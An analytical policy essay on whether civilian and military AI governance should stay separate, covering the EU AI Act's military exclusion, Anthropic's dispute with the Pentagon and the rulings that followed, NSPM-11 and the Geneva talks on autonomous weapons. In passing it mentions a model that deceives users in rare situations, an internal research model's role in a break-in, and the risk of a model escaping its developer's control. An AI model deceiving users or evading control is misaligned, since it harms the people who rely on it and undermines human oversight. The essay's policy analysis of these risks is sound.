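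Other refusals had different grounds. The UK government, for example, did not cite an exclusion when it answered the House of Lords committee about the Bletchley principles. Civil society groups failed to get the European exclusions deleted, which shows that governments wanted the clauses but not that the clauses prevented a joint discussion. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and urged nuclear-armed states to leave any decision on nuclear use to humans. He has also recommended a dedicated process on military AI, which would add another separate forum.

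Some policy documents connect civilian and military AI despite the split. Bruun and colleagues note that Guterres's 2025 report on military AI mentions the Bletchley Declaration among relevant initiatives. They also note that the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 includes defence among 11 sectors in which it wants faster adoption of AI, which they call a departure from the EU's usual separation of civilian and military AI. The AI Act's exclusion did not prevent this, but the strategy promotes military AI without adding safety duties, so it connects the two only in industrial policy.

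The UN Security Council is a better comparison because no exclusion stops it from discussing civilian and military AI together. The United Kingdom, the United States and South Korea convened meetings there on AI and international security in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At South Korea's meeting, governments discussed misuse and loss of control, the two risks on the Bletchley agenda, and the hosts launched a report by a commission that the first REAIM summit had set up. Yet Ariga points out that the Council has adopted no resolution on AI in warfare. The comparison is imperfect because the permanent members can veto a resolution, but it suggests that governments can discuss the two subjects together without getting closer to common rules.

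There is no clear known case in which an exclusion alone defeated a proposal to address civilian and military AI together. This is only weak evidence that the exclusions are harmless, because officials may never propose a subject they know is out of scope.

### The records that would settle the question

The most useful documents would be governments' comments on the second revision of the panel resolution, from the weeks before 24 June 2025, which should show who asked for the military limit and why. Comments citing the AI Act would support the view that European exclusions spread, while comments citing the First Committee would support the explanation based on separate institutions. Objections to any scrutiny of a country's armed forces would suggest a more basic unwillingness to accept oversight. Comments on the Compact from before 26 June 2024 could answer the same question for the previous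 year.

The UK government's planning papers for Bletchley and its correspondence with China would show whether the UK dropped military AI to secure China's attendance or never considered including it. For the Council of Europe convention, the missing records are those of the drafting group that met in confidence.

Records from the panel and the Global Dialogue would be better evidence of what the exclusions do now. They could show whether a chair has cut off a discussion of military AI, or whether panel members have dropped a topic because of the mandate. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Compact, which is due in 2027. If a government proposed deleting the military limit at that review, governments that wanted to keep it would have to defend it on grounds other than a lack of legal power.

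## Which limits apply when a military uses a frontier model

The three positions also disagree about which limits still apply to a frontier model once a military uses it. If civilian rules still apply when a defence ministry uses the model, the two tracks overlap where critics most want them to. If those rules lapse, the remaining limits are the developer's own conditions and the government's orders to its forces.

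Suppose a company trains a frontier model, offers it to the public in the EU, and then sells it to a European defence ministry for analysing intelligence and planning operations. The AI Act covers the company's release of the model but not the ministry's use of it.

### Training and release under the AI Act

Article 2(8) leaves most research and development outside the Act until a model reaches the market. The one earlier duty is to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or the developer learns that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk.

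The main duties begin when the company places the model on the EU market. Under Article 53, the company must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build systems on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the company to test the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

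None of these duties depends on who the customers are, and Article 2(3) exempts only "AI systems" that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, not AI models. The same article's exclusions for scientific research and for development before release refer to both systems and models, which suggests that the drafters left models out of Article 2(3) deliberately.

The Act can apply to a model that the public never gets to use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume the Act excludes their in-house models. One of OpenAI's internal research models had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš's argument concerns companies, but it also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that only a ministry uses.

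### Three ways for a ministry to get a model

The easiest case is a model that a company offers to the public and also sells to a ministry. The company keeps all its duties because it has already placed the model on the market. Even if the exclusion in Article 2(3) covered models, it would not apply here because the model does not serve "exclusively" military purposes. The ministry has no duties for a system that it builds on the model and uses only for defence.

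However, the company would find it hard to fulfil its duty to report serious incidents. If the ministry's planning tool picked the wrong building and people died, the company might never find out, and the Act would not require the ministry to tell the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records, for example, that Anthropic cannot see what the US Defense Department types into its models.

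A variant tuned for a ministry is harder to classify. Tuning means training a finished model further, for example on military documents or to make it refuse fewer requests. If the company does this itself, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support treating the variant as part of the original model, because they count a provider's later development as part of the same model's life cycle. The company would then have to consider the variant in its risk assessment. The company could reply that the variant is a separate product that only the ministry receives, so the exclusion should cover it.

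The ministry or a contractor might tune the model instead. Under the same guidelines, whoever modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Tuning rarely takes that much. The original company would keep its duties for the version it released, and probably nobody would have to test the version the army uses. This gap matters because tuning can remove the behaviour that the original tests measured.

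Whether the Act applies is least clear when a company builds a general-purpose model only for a ministry. On a literal reading, it does, because supplying a model to a single customer counts as placing it on the market and the exclusion does not mention models.

The opposing argument starts from the first part of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security from the whole Act, including its rules on models. It would also be odd to exempt a ministry's secret system while requiring the supplier to report to the EU on the model inside it. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU is a practical obstacle to this reporting, because it allows a member state to withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

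The text better supports the literal reading, but the national security argument would probably succeed for a model that never leaves a classified network. That argument is weaker if the company reuses the model or its training data in commercial products. A specialised model that only recognises radar signals would not raise the issue, because it is not general-purpose.

A ministry that trains its own model does not supply it to anyone else, so on an ordinary reading it does not place the model on the market. Under Recital 97, however, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts purely internal use only if it does not affect people's rights, and intelligence work often does. The ministry would therefore have to rely on its national security powers.

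In all three cases, the remaining duties apply to the model's provider. The Act does not limit which targets an army chooses with the model or whom an intelligence service watches with it.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

A developer can still set its own limits. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, points out that a European company refusing a military use could rely only on its contract, because the AI Act gives no regulator authority over such a dispute. Anthropic's conflict with the US Defense Department is the main test so far of how strong such a contract is.

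US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic limits the public version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain values and refuse some tasks, runs software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and has customers agree to a usage policy. The monitoring software in Claude Gov is weaker because it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the risk scores it records.

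The usage policy for the department was also looser than the public one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits on the department.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit says autonomous warfare with Claude could involve the model identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack were met, and launching the strike.

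Anthropic gave different reasons for its limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". A more capable model could in principle remove the objection about reliability, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

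### From the Pentagon's demand to the designation

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

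Anthropic and the Pentagon also clashed after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid on Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

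Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors.

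Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### The August and September rulings

According to Anthropic's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), Hegseth had made two separate designations, each under a different law. The company challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review it. The California court suspended the first designation on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the second. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges did not want to manage how the department obtained vital AI during an active military conflict.

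| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The broadest act it covers | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Final ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
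| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's speech | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The department first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government dropped that argument. It then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but Lin found that risk no greater than with many other software suppliers. The remaining difference between Anthropic and those suppliers was "trust", and Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

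Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, since several agencies were discussing how to use Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California emphasised that the department is free to choose another supplier but not to impose these penalties.

The D.C. Circuit majority focused on Anthropic's power over how its models behave. The company trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

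*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests could therefore pose a supply-chain risk even if its intentions are good. The majority accepted that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, but noted that the department would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape them.

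Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", point to deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

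The two rulings conflict less on the supply-chain laws than their outcomes suggest. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of section 3252. The rulings do conflict on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument about timing, which was that the department kept expanding its business with Anthropic while the company campaigned for AI safety for years, and acted only once the contract talks failed. Lin relied more on what officials wrote, including Michael's complaint that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

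Lin and the appeals court also disagreed about whether the department could act before hearing Anthropic's objections. Lin saw no urgency that justified this, while the appeals court accepted the need to move quickly.

The government's best argument is that a military must know in advance whether its software will work. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two limits, but only if officials called the company in real time, which could be impossible during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the appeals court, writes that Lin gave too little weight to this operational uncertainty (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer, 2026).

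Anthropic's lawyer replied that the department could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is a convincing objection to the designation, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the department's systems. But it also shows how little a contract protects, since a developer can keep its own model out of autonomous weapons but can't stop the army from using a competitor's. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

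Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Lin's ruling set aside the other designation, and the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

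The litigation may come too late to restore the original arrangement. According to Constantin, Michael said in September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month.

### What NSPM-11 orders

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. That same week, the Department of Defense had reaffirmed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The memorandum does not name Anthropic, but several of its provisions deal with the issues in the company's dispute with the department.

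Defence and intelligence agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position, because an agency that dislikes one company's conditions can switch to another.

The White House also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must do this "through contractual clauses or other means". They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year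 and must report it to the White House.

In its client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Suppliers would then agree in advance to give up powers that a developer might want in an emergency. For example, if a company discovered after delivery that its model deceives users in rare situations, it could withdraw the model from a commercial customer within hours. But a defence agency under such a contract could keep using the model, and the company could only warn the agency and offer a replacement.

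A reasonable argument for this is that soldiers who rely on a model in combat could die if the company switched it off, even for a good reason. The agency may also know more than the company about the consequences of losing the model at that moment. But the company may be the only one that understands a fault in the model, and the memorandum has no procedure for a developer that believes its own model has become dangerous.

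The ban on preventing use plainly covers a remote off-switch, but whether it covers refusals that a company trains into a model is less clear. The agency tested and accepted the model with those refusals, so the government arguably approved them. But a model that declines to plan a lawful strike does prevent that use. The D.C. Circuit's later reading of "manipulate", though it concerned another law, suggests that at least some judges would regard trained refusals as a form of supplier control.

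NSPM-11 keeps several safeguards besides its ban on unlawful surveillance. Agencies must test AI for reliability and security, and must be able to monitor what it does and correct it. They may not use it to censor free speech. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations.

The surveillance ban does not replace Anthropic's limit, because Anthropic also wanted to exclude mass surveillance that the law might allow. For example, agencies could buy location records from data brokers and have a model build profiles of millions of Americans. If a court found this lawful, the memorandum would permit it.

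Enforcement is also internal. The memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it against the government in court, and part of the policy is in a classified annex. A person harmed by military AI would have to rely on the Constitution or an ordinary statute. A future president could also rewrite or remove the safeguards without Congress.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Laws passed by Congress would be harder to remove. So far they mostly require reports and assessments of military AI, such as the annual reports on autonomous weapons and the planned standard for assessing AI models. These laws would help Congress learn if the department had put a frontier model in a weapon, but would not forbid the department from doing so.

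Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 states as US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, such as the requirement that a human act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A stricter bill from 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. It would have covered only the launch, so a frontier model could still have advised the president.

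After the dispute with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. Like Anthropic's limits, it would restrict the department's use of AI for killing without human authorisation and for spying on Americans. It would also keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. Such a law would bind the department whichever company supplied the model, which no contract can do. It would also answer Hegseth's complaint about a company having a veto over military operations, because elected representatives would set the limits.

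The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put the review of autonomous weapons into law, but it would not prohibit any use outright. It would also do little to limit surveillance, because a model that searches Americans' records is not a weapon.

In response to NSPM-11, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether rapid AI adoption was leaving Americans exposed, according to *Trump signs NSPM-11 to rush AI into military, block China* (Stan, 2026). Hearings can reveal how agencies use frontier models, but limiting that use requires legislation.

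### The limits that remain

| Limit on a frontier model | Source | Effect when a military uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, risk assessment and security of a public model | AI Act | Survives, as a duty of the developer |
| The same duties for a model built only for a ministry | AI Act | Disputed |
| Bans and high-risk duties for AI systems | AI Act | Lapse if the use is exclusively military |
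| Refusals trained into the model | Developer's choice | Survive unless someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Bans on particular uses | Contract | Last only while the customer accepts them |
| Developer's power to withdraw or alter the model | Contract and technical access | Lapses under NSPM-11 for systems on which US forces depend |
| Ban on unlawful surveillance | US law, repeated in NSPM-11 | Survives, but permits lawful mass surveillance |
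| Legal and safety reviews of weapons | Humanitarian law and US directive | Apply if the model is part of a weapon |

When a military uses a frontier model, civilian rules on how the company makes the model still apply, but rules on how people use it do not. This supports the third position until the model is delivered, since a ministry that buys a public model benefits from the tests that civilian law required. After delivery, the critics have the stronger case, because a model that helps officers choose targets may be neither a civilian system under the AI Act nor clearly a weapon under the military rules. The international law on attacks still binds the officers, but it sets no testing standard for the model.

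In the EU, the Commission could clarify much of this by stating whether Article 2(3) covers models and whether a variant tuned for a ministry counts as a new model. Only the Court of Justice could give a binding answer, perhaps after a developer challenged a fine or a demand for documents about a model it had supplied only to a ministry.

In the United States, the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court could decide whether the government may treat a developer's openly stated restrictions as a supply-chain risk. A win for Anthropic would make it safer for companies to refuse particular uses, but would not oblige the department to buy from them. The contract rules that agencies write under NSPM-11 could settle whether a model's trained refusal counts as preventing use. If it does, a developer might have to supply a version without that refusal or give up the contract.

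## Whether joining the tracks would cost agreement

The third disagreement is about bargaining. Defenders of separation say that leaving military AI out of the civilian texts let more governments sign them. Critics reply that governments got those signatures by postponing the hardest subject. Nobody can rerun the negotiations with a different text, so the evidence is indirect and consists of who signed what and how talks went when both civilian and military AI came up.

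### Signatures on the civilian and military texts

At first sight, the figures support keeping the civilian and military tracks separate. All 28 countries that attended the Bletchley summit, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, while support for the REAIM texts on military AI has fallen.

| REAIM summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 60 states | Yes | Yes |
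| Seoul, September 2024 | 60 or 61 of 96 states | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states | No | No |

For the Seoul summit, The Japan Times reported 60 endorsements, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) counted 61. The newspaper lists Russia among the participants that refused to endorse, whereas the foundation writes that the summit excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Ariga and Digital Pakistan both report that 35 of 85 participants endorsed at A Coruña.

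The comparison is weak evidence, because the United States and China treated military and civilian AI much the same way in the years when both series of summits met. In 2023 they both endorsed the REAIM call to action and the Bletchley Declaration. In 2024 the United States signed the Seoul Declaration on frontier AI and the REAIM Blueprint, and China signed neither. Leaving out armed forces also did not guarantee American support, since the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 although the statement had no military clause.

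The texts also differ in content. The Bletchley Declaration sets out general aims, while the 2026 REAIM text has 20 principles, which cover clear command structures, risk assessments and training for the people who operate military AI. Digital Pakistan reports that some Western allies hesitated over this attempt to tighten the earlier principles. The fall from 60 to 35 may therefore reflect a more demanding text, a new US administration, or both. Ariga adds that some governments were unsure about their relations with Washington or Beijing and did not want to endorse principles that might later cause trouble with either.

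The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gives two possible explanations for China's refusal in 2024. Some observers suspect that China wanted to be free to build AI into its forces as fast as the United States. China also prefers agreements made at the UN to those it thinks the West dominates. Only the first explanation concerns military AI, and the second would apply just as well to a summit on frontier models.

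Votes in the UN General Assembly are a fairer comparison, because the same states vote under the same rules. In 2025, the Assembly adopted the resolution on the civilian panel unanimously and the one on military AI by a majority, with Russia and the United States voting against. An agreement on military AI without those two states would leave out two of the largest armed forces.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Washington and Shenzhen

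Presidents Trump and Xi discussed civilian and military matters together at two summits in autumn 2026. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item on the official Chinese list of results, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. After the eighth item, the list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

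So even at one summit, the governments kept AI and military crises in separate arrangements. The list does not define an AI incident, so if a drone's software failed and the drone flew at an American ship, officials might not know whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs and described the Chinese statement as light on details.

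They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, reported the military part in a television interview the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither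 government has explained how it would work.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways during the interview. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would require an officer to take part each time a model chose a target for a single drone, while the second might allow that strike with no human involved. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, since an officer who approves a list of 200 targets in two minutes is involved but has little control over the decisions.

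These summits show that governments can discuss military AI alongside tariffs and AI safety without the talks breaking down. Neither side has accepted a written limit on its forces, however, so the summits don't show that combining these topics produces commitments. Bessent denied any link between the human-control agreement and competition over AI. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, so the United States was not offering chips in return for military restraint.

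### The November decision in Geneva

The CCW conference in Geneva ended two days after the Shenzhen meeting. It covered autonomous weapons but not frontier AI, and it still almost produced nothing.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states start negotiating rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They had reason to expect support, since Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted more than 70 governments that saw the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations.

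*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what happened next. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors about closed meetings. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. Most states then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all the plan's main parts were in square brackets, meaning they were still in dispute. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared that hardly anyone could explain.

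At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

States now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have not decided whether it will ban any weapon or merely restate existing law, or whether it will be binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the rules could be optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more negative view. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. In this account, the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but only Russia objected during the last hours.

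Defenders of separation see the Geneva talks as a warning. If the same package had contained rules on testing frontier models, Russia's objection to one verb could have held up those rules too. Critics can answer that the talks have left out frontier AI for 13 years and still not produced a weapons treaty. That record is a reason to doubt the forum, but it does not show that a larger agenda would have persuaded Russia.

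### Whether the Geneva rules could reach general-purpose models

The tracks might partly join without anyone deciding to link them, if rules on autonomous weapons also covered the AI models inside those weapons. Whether they would depends largely on the description of these weapons that the experts adopted in September 2026, assuming the new work keeps it.

They described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!, illustrates the difference with a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two do operate together in a looser sense. The group's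 chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts it.

Sari also describes networks in which one sensor collects data, an "analytical engine" processes it and a weapon acts on the result. A general-purpose model could be that engine. For example, an army might connect a commercial model to its drones to read the camera images and pass on coordinates. On the broad reading, the model would be a component of an autonomous weapon whenever the drones could attack without an operator. Sari thinks such components might need a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I.

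The same model would probably fall outside the description if it only wrote a list of targets for officers who then ordered each strike. Even on the broad reading, the rules would apply to what a state does with the model in a weapon and would not require a developer to test the model before release. Geneva could thus cover some military uses of frontier AI, but the risks discussed at Bletchley, such as a model escaping its developer's control, would still need separate rules.

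### Arguments for linking the subjects

*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, July 2026) treats battlefield AI and catastrophic AI risk as one security problem. Kritski and Almeida argue that governments accept limits on a technology once people recognise an extreme danger, citing nuclear arms control and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. On this view, fear of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids could also build support for limits on autonomous weapons. Their argument is about public opinion more than treaty design, since they don't propose one agreement covering both problems. Their examples are also separate treaties, each for one kind of weapon.

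Verification is a more practical reason for joining the tracks. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, describes a "double-distinguishability problem" in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, part of an exchange between American and Chinese specialists. It is hard to see whether a drone uses AI, and hacking software can sit on civilian as well as military networks. Inspectors who could visit only military sites would miss a good deal. If they have to look at civilian computers anyway, one inspection system could in principle check promises about both weapons and frontier models.

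Kahl is more cautious. Inspections that thorough could expose each side's weaknesses to the other's spies, which might put both governments off. Kahl would start with steps that need little verification, such as a shared vocabulary for AI failures, advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, and an exchange of documents, but not code, on how each military tests its AI. These steps could lead to a broader dialogue. The two governments would also work "in parallel" on misuse by non-state groups and on loss of control, but Kahl doesn't make progress on those problems depend on progress on military AI, or the reverse.

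Ariga goes further and proposes offering benefits in one area in exchange for commitments in another, through Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and other AI hardware. Its members could agree on common requirements for testing, documentation and incident reports, and make access to shared computing power or joint projects conditional on meeting them. For example, a defence ministry that wanted the computing power would first have to test its targeting software. The Netherlands and South Korea are important in both Pax Silica and REAIM, so they could connect the two.

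This plan does not need Russian or Chinese consent. Its weak point is that allies would have to persuade the United States. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy calls for putting frontier models into operational use within 30 days of their public release, and a serious testing programme could easily take longer. Ariga also concedes that allies depend on American technology, and compares this to the F-35 fighter, which other countries fly with software the United States controls. Governments in that position may hesitate to set conditions for their supplier.

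### Arguments against linking them

Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, wants an international agreement limited to four extreme risks: escalation through cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The reasoning, according to an article republished by GCSP, is that governments rarely begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they began with narrow, practical measures and added to them. For AI, the first measures could be tests before release and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. The agreement would cover only the largest models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

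Waslekar's list is narrow, but it isn't purely civilian. The article's examples of cyber escalation include attacks by hostile states and the use of a model to probe nuclear command systems. A government that signed such an agreement could hardly claim that it didn't apply to its own military hackers. The proposal would exclude most military AI for not being dangerous enough, whereas the European exclusions depend on the system's purpose.

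Xiao (2025) comes closer to the defenders' position in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Chinese contribution to the same exchange as Kahl's. Xiao advises China and the United States to mark off the sensitive areas where cooperation is not feasible and work together on less sensitive ones, such as AI safety principles and best practices. This is because the two sides mistrust each other, and each tends to read the other's precautions as threats. But Xiao also warns both governments against continually enlarging the sensitive areas. As proof that rivals can agree on a military matter of the highest importance, Xiao cites the understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

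A deadlock on one subject is most likely to stop the other when both are in a single text that needs consensus, so moving frontier AI into the CCW talks looks like a poor idea. The risk is much smaller with separate texts at the same meeting, because one can fail without stopping the other. The defenders' argument is therefore strong against a single treaty under CCW rules but weak against an agenda that covers both subjects.

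### What would favour each side

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written rule on human control of military AI, published together with results from the AI dialogue, would be the best evidence so far that the subjects can advance together. If a dispute over that rule delayed the channel for AI incidents, that would support Xiao's advice to start with the less sensitive work.

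If the Geneva talks produce a binding protocol with real prohibitions by 2028, that would support keeping the tracks separate, because a forum devoted to weapons would have reached agreement on its own. Another weak text would strengthen Løvold's view that states serious about such rules must pursue them outside the CCW, but it would not prove that the tracks should be joined, since joint talks might also have failed. The test of Ariga's proposal is whether any defence ministry changes how it checks its AI in order to keep its access to chips or computing power.

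The claim about signatures would be the easiest to test. The host of a future frontier AI summit could take a text governments had already accepted and add one sentence applying it to their armed forces. If the United States or China then refused to sign and cited that sentence as the reason, the defenders would have the evidence they now lack.
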